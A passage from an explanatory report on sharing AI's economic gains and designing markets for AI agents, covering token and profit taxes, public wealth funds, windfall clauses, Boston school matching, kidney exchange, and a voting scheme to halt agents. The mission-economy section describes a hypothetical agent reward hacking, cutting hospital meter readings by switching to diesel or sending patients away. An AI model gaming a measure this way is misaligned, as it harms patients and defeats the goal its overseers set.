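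Even when a contribution earns money, the money goes to whoever controls the website where it appeared. A freelance journalist gets a share only if her contract provides for one, and a forum member whose repair advice appears in a thousand answers probably gets nothing. Similarly, Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway, in a closed beta for sellers in the United States, lets the operator of an online tool charge agents for each request, but the volunteers who wrote the free code inside that tool have no way to charge for their work. Tracing such a contribution would often cost more than it earns, which is one argument for also paying people regardless of what they contributed.

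## Taxes, public funds and dividends

Someone who owns no agent and has never written anything an agent could use gets nothing under the rules described so far. To pay her, somebody has to collect money, or something else of value, from the people who profit from AI. Proposals differ mainly in what they charge:

| Instrument | What it charges | Who pays whom | Who receives | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
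| Token tax | Text that AI models process | AI companies (and, through higher prices, their customers) pay the government | Whoever the government supports | Run a model privately, or call personal use business use |
| Profit or capital tax | Profits, gains from selling shares, or hardware | Companies and shareholders pay the government | Whoever the government supports | Book profits in a low-tax country |
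| Windfall clause | Profits above a very high threshold | Companies that signed pay a charity or fund | The people named in the pledge | Don't sign, or keep profits under the threshold |
| Public fund | Company shares, or taxes to buy them | Shareholders or taxpayers pay the fund | Citizens, as dividends | Move the business to a company the rules don't cover |
| Computing allotment | Computing capacity | AI companies supply it, with or without payment | Each registered person | Register twice |

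### Why wages may not pay for it

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. If wages make up 60% of national income and the average tax on them is 25%, the tax raises 15% of national income. If AI does so much of the work that wages fall to 20% of national income, the same tax raises only 5%, and the government would need a rate of 75% to collect the same share as before. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) prove that the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%.

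For an economy like this, they favour taxing what people buy. A constant 25% tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a single 20% levy on existing wealth. Either way, $100 of wages or existing savings buys $80 of goods. The purchase tax therefore reaches people who live off AI shares, at least when they spend.

Equal payments to everyone would make the system progressive. If one person buys $20,000 of goods and another buys $180,000, a 25% tax on those purchases raises $50,000. Each person gets $25,000 back, so the first gains $20,000 overall and the second loses $20,000.

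(Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The Brookings Institution, which published *Public finance in the age of AI*, says that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.)

### Taxing the use of AI

AI companies often bill business customers by the *token*, a unit of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one. A token tax would add a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has discussed the idea. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) concedes that such taxes would directly reduce the company's revenue and profit. But a tax on the whole industry would hurt Anthropic less than a tax it paid alone.

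A fixed tax per token would affect models unevenly. At $1 per million tokens, a small model that sells for 50 cents per million would triple in price, while one that sells for $25 would cost 4% more. A company could also redesign its tokens to hold twice as much text and halve its tax bill. Taxing a percentage of the price solves both problems, but a company that includes AI in a larger software subscription could still claim that most of the price was for something else.

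Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when consumers buy them. Suppose a law firm can have a document checked by AI for $9 or by another method for $9.50. A 10% tax on the firm's purchase would raise the price of AI to $9.90, so the firm would choose the other method. The work would then cost 50 cents more, and the government would collect nothing. A value-added tax, which most rich countries already have, refunds the tax that businesses pay on what they buy. Under that system, the firm would choose AI, and its client would pay tax on the finished service.

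This makes the distinction between business and private use important. A freelancer whose agent both finds clients and plans her holiday has a reason to report all of its use as business use. The government would also collect much less than from a tax on every token.

### Taxing profits instead

ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, opposes any tax on AI use itself. It distinguishes a new tax on adopting AI from modernising existing taxes on profits, capital gains or consumption.

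One argument for taxing profits is that a company has less reason to pass the tax on to its customers. Suppose a company earns its largest possible profit by charging $20 a month. If the government takes 30% of the profit, $20 is still the best price, because 70% of the largest profit is more than 70% of any smaller one. A $2 tax on each subscription, however, raises the cost of serving every customer, and the company will usually pass some of it on. Students and small businesses may therefore pay part of a tax presented as a charge on AI companies.

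A profit tax can still discourage investment. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and investors won't build it unless they expect at least $8 million a year. Economists call that minimum the *normal return* and anything above it *rent*. If the data centre earns $20 million, the government can take half of the $12 million rent, and the investors still get $14 million. But if the government takes half of *all* profit, a second data centre expected to earn $10 million would leave its investors only $5 million, so nobody would build it. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want to tax rents heavily and leave the normal return untaxed, at least while people still buy most of what the economy produces.

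Rent is hard to identify when investment is risky. Suppose ten start-ups spend $100 million each. Nine fail, and the tenth brings in $1.2 billion. Its profit of $1.1 billion looks excessive, but the ten investments together earned only 20%. If the government takes half of the winner's profit and gives the losers nothing, investors as a group get back $650 million of the $1 billion they spent.

A *cash-flow tax* would avoid this. At a rate of 50%, the government refunds half of each start-up's spending when it occurs and later takes half of the $1.2 billion. Investors put up $500 million and receive $600 million, still a 20% return. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that treating gains and losses alike is difficult in practice, and in this example it would mean paying large refunds to nine failed AI companies.

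Companies can also move profits abroad on paper. Anthropic summarised a proposal by the tax scholar David Gamage to combine a multinational's worldwide profits and tax them according to where its customers are. If a company made $10 billion in profit and 40% of its sales were in the United States, the US would tax $4 billion of that profit, wherever the company had booked it. A token tax based on the customer's location would also be hard to avoid by moving the company. The argument that companies will relocate therefore applies mainly to taxes based on where a company or its hardware is. A tax on owning computing hardware, for instance, gives companies a reason to build data centres elsewhere.

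Further in the future, AI systems might own or absorb most resources for purposes that never benefit people. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In their simple model, the best annual tax rate on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. If that capital were worth $100 trillion, the tax would raise $4 trillion in the first year and leave the rest to grow.

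### What a 5% levy would raise

If two large AI companies had a combined annual revenue of $135 billion, a 5% levy would raise $6.75 billion a year, or about $20 for each US resident.

Raising the rate would not make the payments large enough to live on. Even if the government took all of both companies' revenue, each resident would get only about $395. To pay everyone $1,000 a year from a 5% levy, the taxed revenue would have to grow about fiftyfold, to $6.8 trillion, which is roughly a fifth of the US economy.

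A dividend large enough to matter would probably have to draw on what businesses other than AI companies, and the owners of those businesses, gain from AI. If AI raised US national income by $3 trillion a year and the government collected a fifth of the increase, it could pay each resident about $1,750 a year. This is an argument for broad taxes on consumption or economic rents over a special levy on the companies that sell tokens.

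The $6.75 billion from the levy would achieve more if it went to fewer people. Anthropic's 2025 collection of ideas includes a programme for workers displaced by automation that would initially cost about $700 million a year. The levy could pay for that more than nine times over. It could instead pay for 675,000 training places at the $10,000 a year that the think tank American Compass suggests.

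Nobody knows when larger sums will be needed. Fortune (2026) reports that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, has argued that AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030. Yet in June, Fortune reported that US unemployment was only 4.3%. Introducing a tax too early may slow useful investment, but if it comes too late, the government will be short of money just as people lose their wages.

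Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) recommends preparing different policies for different rates of unemployment, such as wage insurance at around 5% and longer unemployment benefits at around 10%. Anthropic would turn to new taxes only if unemployment exceeded historical peaks. It lists levies on tokens, computing power or revenue as candidates but does not yet advocate any of them. Anthropic would owe these levies, so it benefits from deferring them. The unemployment rate can miss people who keep their jobs but earn less, so Anthropic also wants governments to monitor wages and labour's share of income.

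### Profits pledged in advance

A company can promise to share extraordinary profits before it knows whether it will earn any. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the *Windfall Clause*, a binding commitment to make payments that depend on the company's profits as a share of world economic output.

Suppose a company pledges 1% of the part of its profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of the part between 1% and 10%. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the company would owe nothing on a profit of $100 billion. With a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe about $171 billion, or about $21 for each person in the world.

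A company has little to lose by signing while such profits seem remote, and signing may earn it goodwill. The clause also avoids the need for many governments to agree on a tax. But only willing companies take part, and they can reduce what they owe. If the $2 trillion company split into ten firms with $200 billion each, and the clause treated them separately, they would owe $8 billion in total. A company could also spend its profits on new data centres every year and never reach the threshold.

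Companies can change such promises, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. It removed the limit in its 2025 restructuring, which gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% instead. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested that leading AI companies commit to "significant, long-term philanthropic or charitable giving", according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. That wording, unlike a windfall clause, specifies no amount.

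### A fund that holds shares

The same OpenAI paper proposes a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies would provide part of the initial money, but The Decoder notes that the paper leaves policymakers and companies to work out the financing. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

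How the fund is financed determines who bears the cost. If the fund bought AI shares with ordinary tax money, the extra demand would tend to benefit existing shareholders, including OpenAI's. Under an *equity tax*, companies would hand over shares instead. A company with 95 million shares could issue 5 million new ones to the fund, which would then own 5% of it. The company would need no cash, but each existing shareholder would own a smaller part of it.

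On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill based on this idea, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The scholars who had proposed the equity tax welcomed the bill in an article for the LPE Project, arguing that it would give the public both revenue and a voice inside the largest AI companies. But a government that owned part of an AI company could face a conflict of interest, because it would lose dividends whenever its safety rules reduced the company's profits.

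Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as a form of insurance. If AI replaces workers, revenue from wage taxes falls, but the shares probably rise in value. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but fewer people need help. An equity tax could discourage investment, though, if investors expected the government to keep taking more shares.

The fund would also have to be very large. A 5% stake in companies worth $3 trillion would be worth $150 billion. Paying out 4% of that each year would give each US resident about $18. An annual dividend of $1,000 would require a fund of about $8.6 trillion.

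Alaska has the best-known fund of this kind. Its constitution requires the state to save at least a quarter of its oil and other mineral royalties, and residents have received an annual dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend. They found no clear effect on total employment, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. (Marinescu now sits on Anthropic's advisory council as well.)

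This is reassuring about modest dividends but doesn't show what would happen if a payment replaced a salary. Alaska also had an easier start, because the state already owned the oil. Its fund holds over $100,000 per resident, but the 2025 dividend was only $1,000 because most of the yearly withdrawal pays for public services. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half during a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court later upheld his power to do so.

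A government would find it harder to take money from individual accounts. Anthropic wants to expand the accounts that the US government now opens for newborns to eventually cover all working-age adults, and to fund them partly with shares in AI companies. Account holders could withdraw money for retraining or moving house. But $1,000 growing at 5% a year becomes only about $2,650 after 20 years, and Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near future.

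### Computing power instead of cash

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, long supported a basic income but now favours "universal basic compute", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Each person would get access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed payment. A government could buy this capacity or require AI companies to set some aside. If the government bought it, OpenAI would be an obvious supplier and could gain a very large customer.

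A programmer might turn $100 of computing power into $500 of work, while a retired bus driver might have no use for it. In 2024 Altman suggested that people could resell their share of the computing power. The bus driver could then get up to $100 for hers, but she would have to find a buyer first, so sending her the money would be simpler.

Unlike cash, an allotment of tokens also loses value if the price of tokens falls. Ten million tokens are worth $100 at $10 per million, but only $10 at $1 per million. A fixed *share* of the country's computing capacity would be safer, because it would grow as companies built more data centres. It would still lose value if capacity grew faster than demand.

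The allotment would attract false identities, as would the equal credits in the auction described earlier. Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways to prove that each account belongs to a different person. BrightID checks people's connections to others who have already proved who they are. Worldcoin, which Altman co-founded, converts a scan of the iris into a code. These methods could exclude people who have few connections or refuse a scan, and some of those people may need the help most.

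### Agents that work on public goals

People can also benefit from agents without receiving money or computing power. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe *mission economies*, in which markets reward agents for progress towards a public goal. The idea builds on the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on using public policy to direct markets towards large social problems.

A city that wants its hospitals to use less electricity might set aside a budget and pay agents for verified savings. One agent might find that the ventilation runs all night in empty offices, and another might negotiate a price for new controls. The market's software would check the meter readings before releasing the money. Patients and taxpayers would benefit whether or not they own an agent, but the city would still need taxes or another source of income to fund the rewards.

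The choice of measure matters because an agent can exploit a bad one. If the city pays for lower meter readings, an agent could earn the reward by switching a hospital to diesel generators or sending its patients elsewhere. Developers call this *reward hacking*. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to coordinate than people because their motives are simpler, but an agent that pursues its reward more single-mindedly will also exploit a bad measure more thoroughly.

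Mission-oriented policies have yet to deliver results in many areas where people have proposed them. Tomašev and colleagues summarise five criticisms by Kirchherr and colleagues (2023). Missions treat contested goals as settled, rely too much on direction from the top, and involve too narrow a range of participants. Progress on one goal can also do harm elsewhere. Finally, missions favour particular solutions in advance. If the city paid only for new ventilation controls, for example, it would shut out an agent that had found a cheaper way to save electricity.

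Someone also has to decide whether electricity matters more than, say, shorter waiting times. Tomašev and colleagues assume that a suitable democratic process has already settled this. Without such a process, the choice could fall to the company that runs the market, which would have a reason to prefer goals that use a lot of computing power.

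## What each profession contributes to the design

Suppose the same city decides that shorter waiting times matter more than electricity. It has 100 specialist appointments next week, 160 residents want one, and each resident has an agent that can search and book. The city needs rules for who gets which appointment.

Economists study such rules, but people in other professions have always helped to write them. In *The Economist as Engineer*, Roth (2002) counts managers, legislators, regulators, lawyers and judges among the designers of economic institutions, and he expected computer programmers to design many of the markets on the internet. Roth had redesigned the system that matches more than 20,000 American doctors a year to their first jobs. None of the theorems in his own book on matching applied directly, because they described simple markets and the real one included couples who wanted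 jobs in the same city. Only the book's counterexamples applied, and they showed what could go wrong but not how often. He compares the work to building a bridge, where physics supplies the basic model but the engineer also has to know about metal, soil and wind. For clinic appointments, people in other professions have much of the equivalent knowledge.

### From the aim to the appeal

Policymakers should first choose the aim, because they answer to voters for it. An hour of a skin specialist's time might cover six patients with rashes or two with suspected cancer, so a designer who maximises the number of patients seen would give every hour to rashes. Engineers who had to pick the aim would probably choose something easy to count, such as the share of patients who get their first choice. Policymakers should also know what the city has the legal power to do. If it runs only three of its ten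 clinics and can't require or pay the others to join, those clinics may keep their best appointments for private customers.

The city then has to decide what gives one resident a stronger claim than another. A booking website that serves whoever clicks first favours residents with the fastest agents, but having a faster agent is no reason to see a doctor sooner. Suppose the city instead ranks patients by an urgency score from 1 to 10. A patient with a 5 could wait indefinitely if new patients with a 6 kept arriving. If every four weeks of waiting added a point, a patient with a 5 would draw level with a new 7 after eight weeks. Neither a theorem nor ethicists alone can settle whether four weeks is the right figure, but ethicists can work out who would lose under each figure and whether the reasons for it are consistent. If no ethicist is involved, a programmer may choose the figure without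 noticing that it is a moral question.

Economists can make the rules hard to game. The city could collect all requests until Friday noon and process them together, so that speed no longer helps. Timing rules affect how people behave. Roth describes how bidders crowded into the last seconds of eBay auctions, which ended at a fixed time, but not of Amazon auctions, which were extended by late bids. It might then seem natural to satisfy as many first choices as possible before looking at second choices.

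Suppose three patients, Ana, Ben and Cleo, all prefer Monday to Tuesday and Tuesday to Friday, and there is one appointment on each day. Ana is the most urgent case and Cleo the least. If the clinic fills first choices before looking at second choices, Cleo's agent can get her Tuesday by pretending it is her first choice. Under deferred acceptance, the rule described earlier for matching workers to jobs, Cleo would hold Tuesday only provisionally. After losing Monday to Ana, Ben would apply for Tuesday and displace Cleo because his case is more urgent.

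| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices first, everyone honest | Monday | Tuesday | Friday |
| First choices first, Cleo lists Tuesday first | Monday | Friday | Tuesday |
| Deferred acceptance, with either list | Monday | Tuesday | Friday |

Deferred acceptance gives agents no reason to lie about which appointments their users want, but the agents could still exaggerate symptoms. A clinician therefore has to set the urgency score, and none of the other professions can replace that judgement. Deferred acceptance may also lose its guarantees when a patient needs a scan and a consultation on the same day, much as couples complicated Roth's work.

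Honest agents can also be wrong. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents' mistakes roughly cancel out in a large market if the mistakes are independent, but not if the agents share a bias. If one popular agent wrongly assumes that its users prefer mornings, the city will overestimate demand for morning clinics.

Technologists have to make sure each resident has only one account, because someone with three would have up to three times the chance in any lottery between equal claims. They also have to keep medical details away from clinics that don't need them, and test whether the software follows the rules the others agreed. Economists should help design these tests because, as Ghoroghi argues, a model's average error is a poor guide once strategic agents know where the model goes wrong. Suppose the clinician uses software that gets 19 out of 20 urgency scores right but adds two points whenever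 a patient mentions pain at night. Agents would soon learn to mention it, and the score would stop measuring urgency.

Lawyers establish who may act for whom, for instance when a carer's agent makes a booking for a person with dementia. They also design the process for challenging a decision. Kolt divides the work similarly for AI agents, using economic theory to identify where delegation goes wrong and the law of agency for principles to deal with it.

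Ghoroghi works through one such challenge in an office building. The building receives a request from the electricity grid to use 120 kilowatts less, and the operator's agent proposes to reduce the cooling. Software that checks the plan estimates that the top floor could reach 28.5°C, allowing for its margin of error. The limit is 28°C, so the software blocks the plan four seconds after receiving it and gives the reason. The agent can submit a milder plan or appeal to human adjudicators, who can examine how accurate the software has been. If the software was wrong, the operator receives compensation. A patient whom the city turns away by mistake needs at least these protections, but she might get only an error message if lawyers don't help design the system.

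### Where the professions conflict

Appeals can undo the economists' work. Sixty residents will go without an appointment next week. If their agents can appeal without giving anything up, all of them will, and a nurse who spends 15 minutes on each appeal would need 15 hours to read them. If well-written appeals succeed more often, residents with better agents will get ahead of people with stronger claims.

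An economist might suggest a $20 deposit, which the city returns if the appeal succeeds. A lawyer might object that people shouldn't have to pay a public body to correct its own mistakes, and an ethicist might add that $20 matters more to some residents than to others. The city could instead make appeals free but limit them to factual errors, such as a missing referral, and hold back three appointments for people who win. Nobody would then lose an appointment because of someone else's appeal, but the city could hand out only 97 at first.

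Letting each profession design its own part separately would be a mistake, because the parts may not fit together. Roth cites California's electricity market, where economists designed some parts and regulators kept control of others. Wholesale prices rose far above the regulated prices utilities could charge customers, and the utilities nearly went bankrupt.

Professions also disagree about whether people may exchange their claims. Suppose two clinics, North and South, have one appointment each. Dana has first claim at North and Eli has first claim at South, because each lives near that clinic, but each would prefer the other's clinic. Farah also wants North, where her claim is weaker than Dana's but stronger than Eli's, and she comes last at South. Under deferred acceptance, Dana gets North, Eli gets South and Farah gets nothing.

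If Dana and Eli swapped, both would be better off and Farah would still get nothing. An economist who counts only the benefits to patients would allow the swap. But Farah could complain that North had treated someone with a weaker claim than hers. The city might also object that it gave Dana her claim to spare her a long journey, not to let her trade it for an appointment across town.

### School places in Boston

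Boston had to make this choice about school places. Until 2005 it used the first-choices-first rule from the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues recall in *The Boston Public School Match* that a *Boston Globe* reporter contacted them after two of them had published a paper on school choice. The newspaper's story led city officials to invite the economists to a meeting in October 2003.

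Boston school officials doubted that parents ranked schools strategically. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) describe asking the officials which elementary school was the most popular. The officials named the Lyndon. When asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, they said of course not, because you couldn't get in without priority.

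The data supported the economists. The Lyndon had 50 places, and 151 families ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. Those 45 had no chance of getting in, because the school filled up in the first round. One parents' group warned its members not to waste their second choice this way, and even the city suggested in its guide that families consider less popular schools for a better chance.

Many families didn't know this or didn't act on it. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 ranked two schools first and second that each had more first-choice applicants than places. Of these, 782 were assigned no school, and 63 would have got a school on their list if they had left out their second choice. Those 63 are less than half a per cent of all the students, but the researchers counted only harm they could demonstrate without knowing which schools families really preferred, so the true figure is probably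 higher.

When the researchers applied both rules to the same lists for elementary schools, 77.9% of children got the school they listed first under the old rule and 73.7% did under deferred acceptance. But the old rule encouraged families to put a safe school first, so its higher figure partly reflected their fear of asking for the school they wanted. A city that judged its clinic mechanism by first choices could be misled in the same way.

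The researchers also found that Boston's written rule was only part of the mechanism. When they applied it to the city's data, they could not reproduce 275 of the kindergarten assignments, or 8.3%. Staff had placed some children by hand and followed some unwritten policies. Anyone who automates an existing system should expect to find similar practices, some of which may exist for good reasons.

The economists offered the city two strategy-proof replacements, deferred acceptance and *top trading cycles*. The second lets students trade priorities as Dana and Eli would. A community taskforce, which had spent more than a year meeting families, initially recommended top trading cycles. But the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, noted that a child receives sibling priority for one particular school, so one could argue that it "should not be traded away". He recommended deferred acceptance, and the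 Boston School Committee adopted it in July 2005.

Payzant's main argument for a new rule was that families could list the schools they really wanted without risking their chance of a place. He also argued that a strategy-proof rule would be fairer because it "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who don't strategise well. Economists had supplied the concept of strategy-proofness and the evidence, but they didn't decide what the priorities were for. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues had told the committee that trading was the better choice if nobody minded students exchanging priorities, and that deferred acceptance might be better if people did.

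### Kidney exchange

People who want to give a kidney to a relative often can't because their blood or tissue types are incompatible. In a *paired exchange*, two such donors each give a kidney to the other's relative. American surgeons were arranging these exchanges before economists became involved. By 2006, the surgeons had carried out an estimated 149 transplants this way, according to *Increasing Supply of Human Organs*, a background paper for the President's Council on Bioethics.

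In 2004, Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed finding kidney exchanges by a version of top trading cycles, and their work contributed to a kidney exchange programme in New England. A cycle could in theory include many pairs, but surgeons wanted to perform all its operations at the same time, because a donor whose relative had already received a kidney might back out. Two pairs need four operating teams and three pairs need six, so the cycles had to be short.

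The surgeons' limit changed the economists' rule, and the new rule required new software. Finding the largest number of transplants becomes very hard when cycles can contain at most three pairs. In 2007, David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm published an algorithm that could handle pools of 10,000 pairs.

*List exchange*, a related practice, raised the strongest ethical concerns. The donor gives a kidney to a stranger on the waiting list, and the donor's relative moves up the list. Type O kidneys suit every blood type, but type O patients can usually take only a type O kidney. Type O donors can therefore usually give directly to a relative, so the donors in list exchanges mostly have other blood types, while many of their relatives are type O. The waiting list tends to gain a type A kidney and lose a type O one. More people get transplants overall, but type O patients who have no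 donor wait longer. The Congressional Research Service (2007) listed type O recipients among the issues these programmes raised, along with informed consent and doctors' duty to do no harm.

The programmes also faced a legal problem. A 1984 law made it a crime to exchange an organ for "valuable consideration", punishable by a fine of up to $50,000 and up to five years in prison. The law was meant to stop people from selling kidneys, but a kidney received for one's wife in return for one's own could also count as valuable consideration. In March 2003, counsel for the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the national transplant system, gave hospitals and their lawyers an analysis, Ritsch's *Intended Recipient Exchanges, Paired Exchanges and NOTA § 301* (2003). Doubts persisted, and California Healthline's *Justice Department OKs Paired Organ Donation*, citing the *Baltimore Sun*, attributes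 the rarity of paired exchanges to the 1984 law.

On 28 March 2007, the Department of Justice's *Legality of Alternative Organ Donation Practices Under 42 U.S.C. § 274e* (2007) concluded that neither paired nor list exchange broke the law. The House of Representatives had already voted 422–0 to clarify the law. In December, U.S. Congress' *Charlie W. Norwood Living Organ Donation Act* (2007) added a sentence saying that the ban does not apply to paired donation. Congressional Research Service's *Living Organ Donation and Valuable Consideration* notes that the Act's effect on list exchange is less clear. Surgeons had a working procedure by 2001 and economists had a way to scale it up by 2004, but hospitals had to wait until 2007 for Congress to remove the legal risk.

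### Formal fairness and justice

Boston's new school assignment rule is fair in the sense that no student loses a place at a school to someone with lower priority there. But fairness in this sense doesn't require the priorities themselves to be fair. At most schools, children who lived within walking distance had priority for half of the places. If homes near good schools cost more, wealthy families can buy that priority, and the assignment will still count as fair while poorer children go to worse schools.

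In a 2020 paper on mechanism design and theories of justice, the economist Zoë Hitzig uses the term *normative gap* for the difference between a mechanism's formal aims and a full account of justice. Even if a mechanism is efficient and strategy-proof given people's claims, a theory of justice also has to cover how they came to have those claims and what they are owed outside the mechanism.

In the clinic example, suppose another 40 residents need a specialist but have no family doctor to refer them. They aren't among the 160 applicants, so no test of how the rule treats applicants will reveal the problem. The city could have an excellent mechanism for appointments and still do more good by hiring family doctors.

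Salomé Viljoen, Jake Goldenfein and Lee McGuigan make a more political criticism in *Design choices* (2021), arguing that digital platforms use mechanism design to gain power over participants through information and to shift costs onto them. Online advertising is a leading example. Such a platform writes the rules, runs the market, keeps the data and profits from the result.

A strategy-proof rule can even add to the platform's power, because it gives people a reason to reveal the most they would pay. In the earlier auction for an hour of computing time, A honestly bid $10 and paid $7. If the auction is weekly, the owner can use that bid to set a minimum price of $9.90 next time, which cuts A's gain from $3 to 10 cents. Bidding honestly is therefore no longer A's best strategy once the auction is repeated, although it was in a single auction.

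Economists can reply that a system isn't neutral just because it wasn't carefully designed. Boston's old rule favoured parents with time and good contacts, and it took economic analysis to show this. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also argue that a transparent mechanism separates technical questions from political ones, though they accept that the political ones will remain as long as good schools are scarce. In the repeated auction, economists can identify the problem and propose a remedy, such as forbidding the owner to use past bids to set prices.

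This reply is convincing for Boston but less so for private platforms. Boston's officials could reject the economists' advice, and they chose a different rule from the one the taskforce first favoured. A platform's economists work for the company that benefits from the rules, and users may have no official to complain to. Analysis also does not always separate technical questions cleanly from political ones, since a designer who takes walking-distance priority as given leaves a political choice in the mechanism.

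The two criticisms also need different remedies. To narrow Hitzig's gap, the city would have to consider who can get a referral as well as the appointments themselves. To address the concern about platforms, it would have to keep control of the system and forbid the contractor from using residents' rankings or medical data for anything else.

### Who writes the rules in December 2026

Companies write most of the detailed rules for AI agents. Card networks decide which agents to register, and large shopping sites decide which to admit. Card networks also supply the chairs of the FIDO Alliance's group on payment standards. Open-source foundations oversee other protocols. The Linux Foundation hosts the foundation for x402 and the Agentic AI Foundation, which it launched in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation's projects include Anthropic's protocol for connecting models to tools.

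Governments have mostly offered voluntary guidance. Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026, advising organisations to limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and help users to act responsibly. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for agents, including how they prove their identity. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but Ghoroghi points out that it deals with AI systems and their providers one at a time. It doesn't expressly cover interactions among many agents that each comply with the law.

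The people who can vote on these rules are a much smaller group than the people who will live with them:

| Rules | Who decides | Who has no vote |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance payment standards | Member organisations, mostly companies | Shoppers, and shops that aren't members |
| Linux Foundation agent protocols | Company representatives on budgets, project engineers on technical changes | Most people who use agents |
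| NIST guidance | Agency staff, after public comment | Everyone who comments |
| Singapore's framework | A government agency | Companies and residents, who can send comments |
| European standards that support the AI Act | National standards bodies | Consumer groups and trade unions, which can join the discussions |

Russia is at an earlier stage. Kommersant's *Токен покажет* (2026) reports on a 27 November discussion at a conference run by the state-controlled bank Sber. The economy minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, said that agents with powers of their own would raise questions about authority, trusted systems and registration. He is willing to try them under an experimental legal regime, for example in small state purchases. Such a trial would let officials and lawyers find problems while little money is at stake.

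Its value would depend on what the ministry measured. Reshetnikov suggested judging the usefulness of AI by the number of tokens that businesses pay for, reasoning that demand shows value. But an agent that needs ten attempts at a task uses roughly ten times as many tokens as one that succeeds on the first. The measure also suits companies that sell AI, including Sber. On the day of the discussion, a company in Sber's group signed an agreement with a federal centre that will teach smaller businesses to use agents.

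Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said that the country's marketplaces already want an exemption from outside agents. He proposed that Gosuslugi, the state's portal for public services, could become a national agent, because it holds a lot of data about its users and is equally distant from all the commercial platforms. Kazakhstan is considering a similar "super-agent" that would combine the agents of its ministries. Such an agent might be neutral between two shops, but not between a resident and the state. Someone contesting a fine, for example, would have to rely on an agent run by the other side. Kommersant quotes three officials on these plans, but no shoppers or small traders.

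In *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, uses kidney exchange and high-frequency trading to illustrate two possible futures. Kidney exchange has clear rules and people who answer for them. High-frequency trading changes faster than regulators can follow, so it can be impossible to say who is responsible for a harmful result. Marwala wants every automated market of national importance in Africa to pass a stress test before launch and to have a named regulator with the power to withdraw it.

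A regulator like this would help the city if its booking system failed, but could not tell the city how many weeks of waiting should equal a point of urgency. Payment companies and standards engineers have no special expertise in that question either. Patients have a stake in the answer, but they may not have chosen the agents that represent them. Ghoroghi expects that tenants, too, will often be represented by agents that someone else commissioned.

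## Giving the people affected a say

Experts can tell the city what each waiting rule would do. Suppose clinicians estimate that adding an urgency point every four weeks would keep the longest wait to five months but make ten urgent patients a year wait an extra week. With a point every eight weeks, only four urgent patients would wait longer, but the longest wait would rise to eight months. Clinicians who agree on these figures could still disagree about which rule to adopt, because the choice depends on who should bear the risk.

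People who don't bear a risk may also take it too lightly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes research that treats choosing an AI model's values as a governance question that needs legitimate input from the people the model affects.

But asking patients doesn't guarantee a good answer. If the six patients with rashes and the two with suspected cancer in the earlier example voted on who should get the skin specialist's hour, the patients with rashes would win. So the city has to think about how to count people's views as well as whether to ask for them.

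### Paying to start or stop an agent

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose letting the people affected by an AI agent control its computing power. The agent can't run without it, so a decision to withhold it needs no separate enforcement. The proposal is a mathematical model with proofs, but it hasn't been tested in experiments.

Suppose a town uses an agent to manage its electricity grid. Before each period, outside evaluators decide whether the agent is safe to run and set a limit on its computing power. The company deploying the agent puts down a deposit. Each verified resident can then put credits towards supporting the agent or halting it. The agent itself has no credits.

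At the deadline, *quadratic funding* measures each side as the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

S⁺ = (Σ √xᵢ)² and S⁻ = (Σ √zⱼ)²

Here xᵢ is what supporter i pays and zⱼ is what objector j pays. An agent that is not yet running may start if the evaluators consider it safe and

S⁺ ≥ H and S⁺ − S⁻ ≥ k_start

H is a minimum level of support. An agent that is already running may continue if net support, S⁺ − S⁻, is at least k_halt, which is no higher than k_start. The computing power released is

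β = min(Γ, ρ(S⁺ − S⁻))

where ρ converts net support into computing power and Γ is the safety ceiling, which no vote can raise. The agent receives a signed licence for this amount, and the chip it runs on stops when the licence runs out or expires. If the agent harms people who objected, they receive the deposit. The residents then decide again for the next period.

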